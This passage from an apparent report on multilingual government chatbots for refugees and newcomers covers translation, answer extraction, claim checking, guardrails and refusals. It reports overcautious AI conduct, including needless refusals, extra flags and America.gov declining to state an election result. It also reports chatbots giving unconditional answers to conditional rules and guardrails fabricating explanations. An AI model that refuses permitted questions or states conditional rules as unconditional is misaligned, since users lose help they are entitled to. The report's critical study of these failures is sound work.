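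This was one question to one model, GPT-3.5, which had no source documents and is long out of date. Nejadgholi and colleagues also read the answers through Google Translate, which may have garbled some vaccine names. The percentages don't describe what a Somali parent would get today. But the Somali answer was polite, fluent and on a related subject, and a staff member skimming a translation might well have approved it. It even resembled a referral, although it didn't tell the parent what to ask the agency for.

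### Three designs

A service whose documents are in German can handle an Arabic question in three ways. The model can read the Arabic question and the German passages and write its answer in Arabic. Software can translate the question into German or English, run every step in that language and translate the answer back. Or the operator can translate the documents into Arabic in advance, so that the whole exchange takes place in Arabic.

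The direct design has the fewest steps in which meaning can get lost, and the results from OMoS-QA and from Gao and colleagues suggest that capable models handle the mix of languages well. Its main drawback in OMoS-QA was extra caution, with 24 wrong flags against 16. Those tests supply the right document, but a live service has to find it first. An Arabic question shares almost no words with a German page, so keyword search barely helps, and retrieval depends on how well the embedding model matches meanings across languages. Answers are also harder to check, because staff who don't read Arabic cannot compare them with the page, and automatic guardrails may score the same answer differently in Farsi and in English.

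Translating the question lets a town use the search, the prompt and the threshold that it has already tested in German. Machine translation is hardly exotic in sensitive settings, since doctors often use it to talk to patients, as *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) notes. Kleinle and colleagues imitated this design by translating their test questions out of German and back again:

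| Question on German documents | Caught, of 55 | Wrongly flagged, of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Original German | 37 | 16 |
| Via Ukrainian and back | 37 | 20 |
| Via French and back | 37 | 21 |
| Via Arabic and back | 36 | 23 |
| Arabic, not translated back | 41 | 24 |

The round trip hardly changed how many unanswerable questions the model caught, but it added four to seven needless flags, probably because the retranslated question no longer uses the page's words. For Arabic, the model caught five fewer unanswerable questions when they were translated back than when they were asked directly, though it found slightly more of the answer sentences (44.1% against 41.8%). Real users' questions would be translated only once, so translation would probably do less harm in practice.

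Asking the answering model to do the translation itself seems to work poorly. When Gorodissky and colleagues added this step to the prompt for questions on English documents, the average score fell for five of six models. Four of those lost two points or less, but GPT-4o mini lost 19.

The greater weakness of this design is in translating the answer back into the user's language. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four open translation and language models on texts about COVID-19 in 30 languages. Translation out of English was consistently worse than translation into it, so a chatbot built this way will tend to translate users' questions more accurately than its own answers. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, and treat anything below 20 as a substantial loss of information.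 For Dari, several of the models scored below 15. Commercial systems may do better, but an aid organisation that wants to run everything on its own servers would have to choose among models like these.

Translation can also change how software rates a message's urgency. In the same study, people judged the urgency of a scenario consistently in every language, but Llama 3.2's labels for the same scenario ranged from "not urgent" to "critical".

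Translating the documents in advance lets a person check each page before anyone relies on it, and lets the operator settle the wording of official terms once. But someone has to repeat the work after every change, and a translated page that misses an update will mislead only the people who read that language. The measurements also don't favour having the model read translated documents. The all-Arabic combination missed more unanswerable questions than any other in OMoS-QA, and da Silva and Eicher found losses even with professional human translations.

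An operator can give the model and the user the same page in different languages. On this evidence, the model should usually work from the original text, and the user should get a link to the translated page. That page has to translate the same version of the text that the model used, or the answer and the page may contradict each other.

### Legal terms, dialect and spelling

Legal terms are a problem in all three designs, because a correct everyday translation can name the wrong procedure. If the woman with the rejected asylum application writes "appeal", it could be translated as *Klage* (a court action), *Widerspruch* (an objection to the authority that made the decision) or *Berufung* (an appeal to a higher court). She needs a *Klage*. If the software picks *Widerspruch*, the search may return a page about challenging a benefits decision, which has a different deadline. The detector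 then accepts the page because it answers the mistranslated question, and the woman gets the wrong deadline. This error is most likely when the software translates the question without the rest of the conversation. A model that processes the whole conversation can at least use her mention of asylum.

Translated documents contain such errors too. Kleinle and colleagues reproduce an English sample page that explains what people may do with a "fictitious certificate". The phrase is a translation of *Fiktionsbescheinigung*, the name of a real document that gives its holder a temporary right of residence. A reader could easily take the English phrase to mean a forgery. A careful answer would explain the term in the user's language and keep the German word next to it, because the user will see that word on the letter and hear it from the clerk.

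Plain language can conflict with exact terms. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) describes a system that turns Italian civil protection warnings into simplified English for people who know little Italian. Such messages have to be both precise in their terms and easy to understand, and an instruction like "move to a higher floor" meets both requirements. The English word "objection" is easier than the German *Widerspruch*, but readers can't tell from it which form to fill in.

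There is much less evidence about how people actually type. Newcomers pick up official words quickly, and an Arabic sentence may contain *Jobcenter* or *Anmeldung* (registering an address) in Latin letters. A translator may leave such a word unchanged, which helps the search, or turn *Anmeldung* into a general word for "registration", which could refer to a school, a course or a car. Arabic speakers often write in a regional dialect, and some use Latin letters and digits instead of the Arabic script. Dari and Farsi are closely related but differ in some vocabulary, so a system tested on questions from Tehran may not recognise a word used in Kabul.

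Kleinle and colleagues leave mixed languages to future experiments, and the other main test datasets consist mostly of tidy sentences in a standard language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos do mention one study by Khullar and colleagues that used real health messages in six South Asian languages. Models judged the urgency of those messages less well when people had written them in Latin letters.

Misspellings can also make an answerable question look unanswerable. Some of NoMIRACL's questions ended up in the unanswerable group because the annotator had misspelled a word and the search found nothing useful. In a live service, a user who made such a mistake would get a needless refusal, and staff reading the log would see what looked like a gap in the documents. The chatbot could reduce this risk by repeating the question in standard wording before it answers, for example "Are you asking how long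 you have to go to court after a rejected asylum application?" A user who meant something else can then correct it, whichever step caused the misunderstanding.

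## Writing the answer and checking it before it is shown

When the system answers a question, it can show sentences copied from the source document or use a language model to write new ones. Kleinle and colleagues chose copying for OMoS-QA because it rules out invented facts, but they found that it can leave out much of the answer.

### How much copied sentences leave out

The models in OMoS-QA picked the sentences on a page that answered the question. These are some of the results for the German test:

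| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, with five examples | 86.7% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, with five examples | 79.0% | 51.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.3% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.9% | 30.0% |
| Mistral-7B, with five examples | 87.6% | 20.3% |
| DeBERTa | 62.6% | 62.4% |

The sentences that Llama-3-70B shows are usually relevant, but they cover less than half of the answer. The average German answer has about five sentences, so the user would see two or three. Recall also falls steadily as answers get longer, so users miss the largest share of the answer when the rules are most complicated.

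Kleinle and colleagues call this a favourable trade-off because it avoids misleading users. Some of the missing sentences are dispensable, because the reference answers include neighbouring sentences that only one of two volunteers had picked. People also disagreed almost as much as the models did. Before the researchers removed the disputed questions, the agreement between two volunteers corresponded to an F1 of 57.8%. The best models scored about 62% on the filtered set, which was easier.

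However, precision and recall count every sentence equally, and a missing exception can do far more harm than a missing introduction. One of the five examples in the researchers' prompts is a question about what a "fictitious certificate" is (the mistranslated residence document, *Fiktionsbescheinigung*). The reference answer is a single sentence, copied from the source page, which says that the document gives a temporary right of residence. Further down, the page says that only one type of certificate, issued under section 81(4) of the Residence Act, lets its holder re-enter Germany. Berlin's official page *Fiktionsbescheinigung* (2026) adds that the type issued under section 81(3) allows neither re-entry nor starting a job. Someone with that type who reads only the copied sentence and then travels home may not be allowed back in.

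The short answer fits the question as worded. But a model that gave it would score 100% on both measures, so the scores can't show whether the trade-off is favourable. An operator could find out by marking every sentence in its test documents that states a deadline, exception or restriction, and measuring recall on those sentences separately.

### Accurate quotations that mislead

A sentence can also change meaning when software takes it out of context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to check 1,600 news summaries that 16 programs had made by copying text from articles. The checkers found at least one potentially misleading fault in 30.3% of the summaries. The most common fault, found in 15.4%, was a word such as "he" or "this" with no clear reference. In 10.7%, a connecting word such as "but" appeared without the statement it responded to.

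According to one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but leave their rubbish behind, so an Indian army team planned to clean it up. A summary left out the sentence about the rubbish, which made it seem that the team was going because most climbers fail.

These programs are old, and many of the faults would only confuse a reader. But the Berlin page could cause a more serious error of this kind. The sentence that rules out re-entry begins with "This certificate", which only an earlier sentence identifies as the section 81(3) type. If a system copied it directly after a sentence about the section 81(4) type, the answer would wrongly rule out re-entry for that type, in official wording. Highlighting the chosen sentences within their original paragraph would prevent this, although the user would have more to read.

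Newer models still have difficulty choosing which text to show. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tests this on research papers, using a system that shows only copied passages. The best extractor, a small specialised model, reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best of several much larger language models. The test has only 100 question-passage pairs, and the researchers found it hard to agree on what was relevant. The system is "hallucination-free" in the sense that it adds no words, but it can still copy the wrong passages.

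### What written answers cost the reader

People find freely written answers more useful than copied snippets, but harder to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people rate seven systems whose output ranged from lists of copied snippets to freely written text. As the output became more freely written, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and people took up to three times as long to verify a citation.

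The researchers' systems used GPT-4, and current models probably cite better. Some of the extra checking time is unavoidable, though, because the reader has to check that a rewritten sentence means the same as the original, as well as checking that it isn't out of context, which is all a quotation requires. The usefulness ratings also need some caution, since an answer that omits an exception is shorter and may seem more helpful.

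In a design between the two extremes, the model writes a connected answer but quotes the sources word for word for its claims, and ordinary software checks that each quotation appears in the source. A town could require this for deadlines, fees and phone numbers, and let the model explain the rest in plain language. For people who don't read German, the service would have to translate the quotations, which brings back some of the risk that copying was meant to remove.

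### Format, links and partial answers in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat writes its answers in new words. The model receives passages and returns its output in JSON, a text format that labels every item. The Government Digital Service says its work on the prompt, including this format and instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance, significantly improved accuracy and completeness and keeps the model from inventing web links. The Service gives no figures for the format alone. A simple way to prevent invented links is to have the model return only the label of each passage it used and have the software look up the address.

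GOV.UK Chat first listed links under each answer so that its developers could see which pages it had selected as relevant. People in tests also began following the links, to read more or to reassure themselves, and the team turned the list into a feature called "Check this answer" (*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

A link helps the user check what the answer contains, but is less useful for discovering what is missing. If an exception is on a page that the search did not find, the answer will not link to it. A newcomer who chose the chatbot because the official page was too difficult also has to read that page to check the answer.

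When GOV.UK does not fully cover a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. The team would rather give a partial answer and state its limits, or give no answer, than mislead the user. A partial answer is also useful when the guidance is complete but the user has left out a fact the rule depends on.

### The tax group's test

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance in the UK, asked GOV.UK Chat some common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

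The best answer was about £5,000 of bank interest. The chatbot correctly explained that people need to register for a tax return because of savings income only if that income is above £10,000. It added that other circumstances might require a return and encouraged the user to check.

Another question was whether someone who gives a house to their sister has to pay capital gains tax, which is a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The chatbot replied that no tax would arise. The government's *Capital Gains Tax* guidance exempts gifts to a husband, wife or civil partner, with some exceptions, and gifts to charity, but "the normal rules apply for gifts to others." LITRG explains elsewhere that for gifts to other relatives, the giver has to work out the gain from the market value at the time of the gift. If the house cost £150,000 and is now worth £250,000, the gain is £100,000 before any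 reliefs or allowances, even though the sister paid nothing.

LITRG does not report which passages the chatbot used. The chatbot may have assumed that a gift without payment produces no gain, or it may have applied the rule for spouses to a sister, dropping the condition that the recipient must be a spouse or civil partner. The second mistake is easy to make because the page explains the exemption in detail and covers everyone else in one short sentence.

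LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension has to return their winter fuel payment. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But the £35,000 limit in the government's *Winter Fuel Payment* guidance applies to total income, and the chatbot treated the pension as the person's only income without saying so. With another £2,500 of taxable savings interest, their total would be £35,500 and they would lose the whole payment.

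The rest of the answer did suggest checking the total and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worries that some people will stop at the first line. The condition should therefore be in that line. A safe partial answer could read:

> You can keep the payment if your £33,000 pension is your only taxable income. If wages, savings interest or other taxable income brings your total for the tax year to over £35,000, HMRC will take the payment back, usually through your tax code. Your partner's income does not count. If you are unsure, you can use the income checker on GOV.UK.

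This is longer than "No", but the first sentence is true whatever other income the user has. The chatbot could also ask about other income before answering, but a user who leaves without replying would get no answer.

Even the rewritten answer omits an exception. The government's policy paper *Income Tax charge on Winter Fuel Payments* (2025) says that people on certain means-tested benefits do not have to pay the money back. The guidance page on the £35,000 limit doesn't mention this, so a model given only that page would have had no source for it.

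For the woman whose asylum application was rejected, the answer should start with the shorter deadline and say when it applies. If she stops reading early, she will believe she has one week rather than two, which is the less dangerous mistake.

LITRG's sample was small, and the group presents its findings as examples. The findings are still informative because both wrong answers treat a conditional rule as unconditional.

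### Which conditions to mention

Researchers have studied such questions for several years. *Chain of Condition* defines a complete answer $A$ as a short answer $a$ together with every condition that the user has not mentioned:

$$A = (a, C^{(u)})$$

Under the definition in *Chain of Condition* (2024), the answer needs no conditions if the set $C^{(u)}$ is empty. For the heating payment, $a$ is "you can keep it" and the set contains one condition, that other taxable income does not bring the total above £35,000. Leaving out conditions the user has already met keeps the answer short.

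*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) tested models on questions about UK government pages, such as whether a widow can get help with funeral costs. The best model answered 64.9% of the yes/no questions correctly, while always saying "yes" would have scored 62.2%. When the score also covered the conditions attached to an answer, models did best if they never named any. This was partly because a model got no credit for a correct answer if it added an unnecessary condition. The operator of a public service should treat a missing condition as the worse error, because it can lead the reader to lose a benefit, while an unnecessary one takes a few seconds to read.

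An operator that builds a similar test should also count failed replies. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), the original ConditionalQA scoring averages only over questions where a system submitted a prediction, so a system that crashes on difficult questions can look better than it is.

These 2021 models are obsolete, but the problem remained in later ones. *MDCR* (2024), a test that spreads the conditions over several documents, found that models missed critical conditions, repeated ones that the user already met and added some from documents that did not apply. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave models a selected set of requests that lacked necessary details. In 41.1% of cases, the models assumed a value without saying so and carried on, as GOV.UK Chat apparently did with the pension.

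### Checking the draft claim by claim

GOV.UK Chat sends each draft through a language model again before the user sees it. According to DSIT's record from October 2025, this guardrail checks for advice, personal data, and unsuitable language, tone or quality. The "No" about the heating payment would probably pass, since it is polite and clear and contains no personal data.

A claim check compares the draft with its sources. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

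1. Software splits the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it collects the passages that the answer cites.
3. A model judges whether those passages support the claim.
4. A claim without any cited evidence counts as unsupported.

Some services shorten passages before the model reads them, to save money. The paper distinguishes between checking a claim against the shortened text and checking it against the original. Checking against the original is safer, because the shortened text may have left out the condition that matters.

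In the heating payment example, the claim is that this user does not have to give the money back. The passage supports that only for someone whose total income is £35,000 or less, and the user has not stated their total income. A strict checker would reject the claim, but one that simply compared £33,000 with £35,000 would repeat the chatbot's mistake. To prevent this, the checker's instructions should require it to list any facts about the user that a claim assumes.

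*VeriCite* (2025) also examines the passages one by one. After the model drafts an answer with citations, the system checks whether each passage helps answer the question and has the model extract the relevant details. A passage that the first draft ignored can therefore still be used.

Checkers also reject good answers. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, about 60% of the errors that an automatic judge flagged were mistakes by the judge, mostly because it penalised conversational phrases and sentences that connected two documents. Other flags were justified, and 12% concerned misapplied law. In one case, according to the source, solicitor-client privilege prevents a certain disclosure, but the answer cited that source to support the opposite claim.

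If a service declines to answer whenever the checker rejects a claim, many of its refusals will be needless. It could instead have the model rewrite the draft, or show the original passage. Deleting the rejected claim is riskier. If the checker wrongly rejects the sentence about the one-week deadline, deleting it leaves an answer that mentions only two weeks.

### Why checkers overlook omissions

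A claim check can catch a rule that has lost its condition. For example, it can reject "you have two weeks to appeal" if the source gives two weeks only for simple rejections. But it can miss an omission: it will approve "after a simple rejection, you have two weeks" even if the answer never mentions the one-week limit, because the source fully supports that statement.

Asking a model whether anything is missing hardly helps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes written from doctors' conversations with patients. They made a flawed copy of each correct note by removing, adding or altering one fact, then had eight versions of an AI judge score both notes. The judges scored the correct note higher in 79–94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when one had been removed, where guessing would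 give 50%.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts from the conversation and then checked whether each one was in the note. A single prompt that combined both steps caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A longer procedure that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Suppose the same rates apply to 1,000 chatbot answers, 100 of which lack an important fact. The single prompt would catch 37 of those 100 and wrongly flag 56 complete answers. The longer procedure would catch 25 and wrongly flag 24.

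A clinical note should keep most of what matters in the conversation, but an answer about appeals should leave out most of the page, so a chatbot's checker would need a narrower list of the deadlines, conditions and exceptions that apply to the question. The checker could make this list from the passages before it processes the draft, but it might still miss roughly two thirds of the omissions. Human reviewers seem less one-sided, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is a good reason to have staff compare a sample of answers with the source pages.

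### Guardrails with written policies

Some requirements for an answer do not appear in the source passages. For example, a page about replacing a passport may recommend contacting the embassy of one's home country, which may put a political refugee in danger. An operator can write such requirements into a policy and have a guardrail score each draft answer against it.

Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested how reliably this works in English and Farsi. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* combines asylum scenarios by Roya Pakzad with guardrail software by Daniel Nissani. Each of the 30 English scenarios had a human-checked Farsi translation. One is about whether an Iranian family can send money in cryptocurrency despite sanctions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60 versions without any source documents.

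Three guardrails then judged each answer against a policy written once in English and once in Farsi. The policy required answers to reflect the real conditions asylum seekers face, acknowledge that procedures vary and change, and recommend qualified help on legal or medical matters. FlowJudge scored answers from 1 to 5, Glider scored them from 0 to 4, and a guardrail based on GPT-5 nano only passed or failed them. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee issues, scored the same answers by hand.

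In this table of average scores, each guardrail column gives the result with the English policy first and the Farsi policy second:

| Answers | Human (1–5) | FlowJudge (1–5) | Human (0–4) | Glider (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 4.53 | 4.83 / 4.96 | 3.62 | 2.62 / 2.00 |
| Gemini, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 / 4.68 | 3.55 | 2.00 / 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 / 4.56 | 3.06 | 2.20 / 1.80 |
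| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 / 4.63 | 2.93 | 1.30 / 1.43 |
| Mistral, English | 4.10 | 4.20 / 4.86 | 3.30 | 2.46 / 1.26 |
| Mistral, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 / 4.82 | 2.36 | 2.06 / 1.68 |

FlowJudge was too generous, especially in Farsi. The human evaluator rated Mistral's Farsi answers about half a point below its English ones, but FlowJudge with the English policy rated them about half a point above. An operator that relied on those scores would have concluded that Farsi speakers got better service. Glider was too strict with every model, and in five of the six rows its scores were further from the human evaluator's when the policy was in Farsi.

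The researchers also counted how often the policy's language alone changed a verdict on the same answer. For FlowJudge and Glider they counted differences of two or more points, and for GPT-5 nano any switch between pass and fail:

| Guardrail | Gemini answers | GPT-4o answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Glider | 22 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
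| GPT-5 nano (average of three runs) | 6 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Glider's verdict changed substantially in 36–53% of cases. FlowJudge looks far more consistent, but it gave nearly everything a high score, so its scores had little room to differ. GPT-5 nano marked 11 of Mistral's 30 English answers as failing under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi policy, while the human evaluator marked none as failing.

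In this experiment, one person provided all the human scores, and Glider and FlowJudge ran only once. Glider might have given some answers different scores on a second run with the same policy, so the policy's language may not account for all of the differences. An operator could measure this variation by repeating the check without changing anything.

The guardrails' explanations were unreliable too. Glider's output faulted an answer for misusing names and terms that did not appear in it, and once described a user as Syrian although the question mentioned no nationality. FlowJudge's output wrongly described an answer as discouraging medical help. Fabrications like these were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. Staff who read the explanation without the Farsi answer would have no way of noticing them.

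In one scenario, an Iranian in Milan whose asylum application had been rejected wanted to know how many days there were to appeal. The models gave answers of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers sometimes differed. The guardrails could not look up the deadline but still assessed the answers, and FlowJudge rated one of them fully compliant and factual.

The researchers recommend giving guardrails access to search. A RAG service already has the relevant passages and can pass them to the guardrail along with the draft. For deadlines, it can add a simpler check without a language model, which extracts every number from the draft, converts Persian or Arabic digits, and stops the answer if a number does not appear in the passages. This would stop an invented 30-day limit, but not a real deadline that belongs to a different procedure.

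## Refusing, referring and responding to urgent questions

The chatbot refuses to answer when a guardrail stops a draft or the search finds nothing useful. A short apology is a nuisance to a user who has time to ask elsewhere, but someone who has to leave their flat tomorrow has only a few hours to find the right office and may give up after reading that apology.

### What a useful refusal contains

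A useful refusal tells the user what the service could not find, what it can say anyway, who can help, how to reach them, and whether there is a deadline to check at once. Suppose a mother writes to a German town's chatbot at ten in the morning: "The bailiff is coming tomorrow to put us out. What can I do?" The town's pages explain tenants' rights in general but not how to stop an eviction. "I cannot answer that" would be true but no help to her. A better reply might read:

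> Two offices can help you today. The court named on your eviction letter can tell you whether you can still ask for a delay. Its desk for people without a lawyer (*Rechtsantragstelle*) closes at 12:00. It will help to have the letter with you. The town's housing emergency office can look for a place for your family to sleep. It is in Room 12 of the town hall and is open until 16:00, and you do not need an appointment. After 16:00, you can call the night number (number). You can show this sentence at either desk: *Wir müssen morgen unsere Wohnung räumen und wissen nicht, wohin.* (We have to leave our flat tomorrow and have nowhere to go.) I did not find a page about stopping an eviction, so I do not know whether a delay is possible for you.

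The chatbot's reply to a tenant facing eviction gives help first and says last what it cannot answer, because she may stop reading once she learns that there is no answer. The reply also doesn't promise that the eviction will be delayed, because under section 765a of the German Code of Civil Procedure, tenants normally have to apply at least two weeks before the eviction date, and only the court can decide whether her case is an exception.

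The town can leave this law out of the language model, but it needs a list of offices with their opening hours, languages and night phone numbers. Someone has to keep that list as current as any other source document.

A refusal can suggest other places to look and still not help the user. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk describes how a UK government team reviewed 200 real question-answer pairs from a RAG system connected to all GOV.UK content. One user asked for the accounts of a Scout group. The system replied that it could not answer directly and suggested searching GOV.UK or making a freedom of information request. Kowalczyk's improved version explains that anyone can see the charity's income and spending in the charity register. Another user asked for the State Pension age and was told only that the system had no specific information and given a link to a pension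 forecast. This refusal was unnecessary, and the improved version replaces it with the age, which is 66 for most people and rising to 67 by March 2028.

### Routing, clarifying questions and partial answers

A service can classify a message before refusing it. GOV.UK Chat does this with a router, a language model that matches the user's intention to one of a fixed set of response strategies. For example, it treats "Hi, how are you?" as a greeting, so it doesn't search the guidance. According to the Government Digital Service, the router is meant to help users ask clearer questions, keep the system from responding to harmful or irrelevant ones, and offer a way forward when the service cannot do what the user wants, such as give advice.

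Applied to newcomers, routing could work like this:

| Message | Route | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| "How long do I have to appeal?" | Ambiguous question | Both time limits, the shorter one first, then a question about the kind of rejection |
| "Should I appeal or go home?" | Request for advice | The time limits, and a counsellor who can discuss the case |
| "What does nursery cost?" (the page covers only who is exempt) | Question with a partial source | Who is exempt, and the office that knows the fees |
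| "Which party has the best asylum policy?" | Out of scope | A short explanation that the service does not cover this |
| "He has locked the door and taken my passport" | Emergency | A fixed reply with numbers to call |

A router can also cause needless refusals. "Should I appeal or go home?" is a request for advice, but the person asking also needs to know the deadline, which the service can give. If the router picks one strategy per message and the strategy for advice is to decline, the person isn't told the deadline. According to DSIT, the GOV.UK Chat team tests its router on correctly labelled questions and measures precision and recall. Such a test should include messages with two intentions.

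GOV.UK Chat can ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, as staff also have to do. In a comment under the Government Digital Service's post about the pilots, one reader asked how to get a letter for aid for their children, and the team had to ask which service the reader meant before it could suggest a contact.

Each clarifying question requires another message from the user and gives them another chance to leave. It's worth asking only if the possible answers lead to different replies. If the service can safely give some information before the user answers, it should. For example, the woman with the rejected asylum application can read that her deadline may be as short as one week while she checks her letter for the word "unfounded".

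Kowalczyk would go further and have the chatbot work out the user's underlying goal, and which of several requests matters most, before it answers. This is plausible for a message that mentions a school place, a lost bus pass and an eviction notice. But Kowalczyk's improved replies are design sketches, with no figures on whether users did better with them, and the chatbot can misjudge the user's goal.

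### Handing the conversation to a person

Frag Integreat answers only from the chosen town's pages, so a person has to answer some questions. Towns can add a counselling function that lets staff take over. The conversation then appears in Zammad, an open-source helpdesk program where several departments can work on the same question. The user keeps writing in their own language, the adviser reads and replies in German, and software translates between them. According to Integreat, a town can also have a welfare organisation or another outside body run the service.

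The adviser cannot check the translation, so a mistranslated legal term can mislead both sides. Short sentences reduce the risk. Users can ask the chatbot a question in any language, but its automatic answers, unlike the counselling, come in the language selected for the content. Someone who has set the app to German for practice and then writes in Arabic in a panic would get a German reply.

Integreat recommends the counselling function to towns that can spare the staff time, and each town sets its own hours. An office open 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week. Suppose the woman with a one-week limit received her letter on Tuesday and asks for an adviser on Friday evening. If someone replies on Monday morning, she has two days left to find a lawyer and file both the appeal and the urgent application. If nobody has told her that the office is closed, she may spend the weekend waiting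 for an answer.

When nobody is on duty, the service should say so before it accepts the question, say when someone will next read messages, and name a helpline that is open now. If no helpline is open, it should say that too and repeat the shortest deadline that might apply. An unanswered handover can be worse than a refusal, because a user who knows that no help is coming will look elsewhere.

GOV.UK Chat cannot yet hand users over to a person. Some people in its pilots wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information, and the team is working on a way to connect users to departments' own support staff. Tahir (2025), in *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash*, describes a father who could not get past the US Social Security Administration's telephone chatbot. He had called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later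 reclaim. The chatbot repeated stock answers to general questions, and pressing keys did nothing. It handled nearly 41% of calls that July, but this figure doesn't show how many callers got what they needed, since a caller who gives up may also count as handled.

Ireland's Department of Justice sent asylum seekers with "urgent" questions to a chatbot, the Dublin Inquirer reported in *the Department of Justice directs asylum seekers to a chatbot*. When people asked about travelling back to their country of birth during the asylum procedure, for instance after a death in the family, the chatbot told them to apply for a travel document by emailing the department's Ministerial Decision Unit. Wendy Lyon, an immigration solicitor, told the newspaper that this unit only handles permission to leave, and that the travel document requires a separate application elsewhere. Anyone who followed this referral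 would lose days at the wrong office and might miss a relative's funeral.

The department has been more positive about its own tests. In a trial of another chatbot, Tara, it rated almost all the answers to immigration questions as correct, according to documents described in the Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* A spokesperson said asylum seekers could also email their questions. An email address is a poor referral for urgent questions unless the user knows how soon someone will reply.

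### Missing source or operator's policy

A service may also refuse because its operator does not want it to answer. America.gov, the US government's chatbot, launched on 29 September 2026. It answers from about 29,000 government websites and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). On the first day it answered questions about the 2020 election from official sources, contradicting President Trump, but while he was still speaking at the launch it began replying that it could not answer "political questions". *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports the same response to questions about whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

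The next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election and got the reply "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). A colleague in Arkansas asked the same question and was told that Biden had won. By the time Lotz's article appeared that day, the chatbot was answering Lotz again. It was also hard to predict which topics the chatbot would refuse. On 30 September, it declined a question about election fraud but still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

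Nobody outside the government knows why the replies changed, and the agency that runs the site did not immediately respond to questions about its guardrails. Someone may have altered the instructions. The experts Lotz spoke to also mention other possible causes. A model may decide a borderline question either way by chance, Gemini and Grok may respond differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. The chatbot probably did not lack a source, because it had answered from official sources the day before and its refusals referred to the purpose of the service.

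Users need to know why the service refused to answer, because their next step depends on the reason. If the service found no source, the user can rephrase the question or call the office, and the operator can add a page. If the operator has excluded the subject, rephrasing wastes time, and the information may be easy to find elsewhere. A vague refusal can also lead the user to think that no official answer exists. America.gov's wording made this worse by describing an election result, which is a matter of official record, as commentary.

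Newcomers ask many factual questions about politically sensitive subjects, such as "Has a court stopped deportations to my country?" If the service refuses to answer because of a policy and the user takes the refusal to mean "no", they may not contest a deportation that a court has forbidden. When the service finds no answer, it can write, "I did not find this in the town's pages." When policy excludes the subject, it can write, "This service does not answer questions about deportation rulings, even when official information exists. The refugee counselling centre does." The second message also lets users and journalists see the policy and object to it.

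### Recognising urgent messages

Five kinds of message need a faster route than the usual search and draft:

| Situation | What a user might write | What the reply should start with |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | "He has my passport and I can't go out" | The emergency number and a helpline for victims, with its languages |
| Self-harm | "I don't want to be here any more" | A crisis line that is open now |
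| Detention | "They took my brother, the flight is tonight" | A lawyer or legal helpline that takes detention cases today |
| Medical emergency | "My baby is hot and won't wake up" | The ambulance number |
| Expiring legal deadline | "The letter came last week, I only understood it now" | The shortest limit that may apply, and where to file today |

None of these five messages contains an obvious alarm word such as "violence", "suicide" or "deadline", so the simplest detector, a list of such words, would miss them all. It would also flag a student's request for a leaflet on domestic violence. A trained classifier or a language model can use the whole message, but some messages remain ambiguous. "I don't want to be here any more" could come from someone thinking of suicide or from someone who hates their shared accommodation. A person would ask which was meant, and the chatbot can do the same,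 as long as it shows the crisis number alongside the question.

Legal deadlines need a different method. Whether a letter that arrived "last week" is an emergency depends on the date it arrived, the type of decision and today's date. The chatbot can ask for the first two, and ordinary software can calculate how much time is left.

Most of the research concerns mental health. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) is broader, with seven categories that include domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse as well as self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Clinicians labelled the test data. Additional training improved the models' detection by up to 5.7 percentage points. The categories do not cover detention or deadlines, so an operator would have to build its own tests for those.

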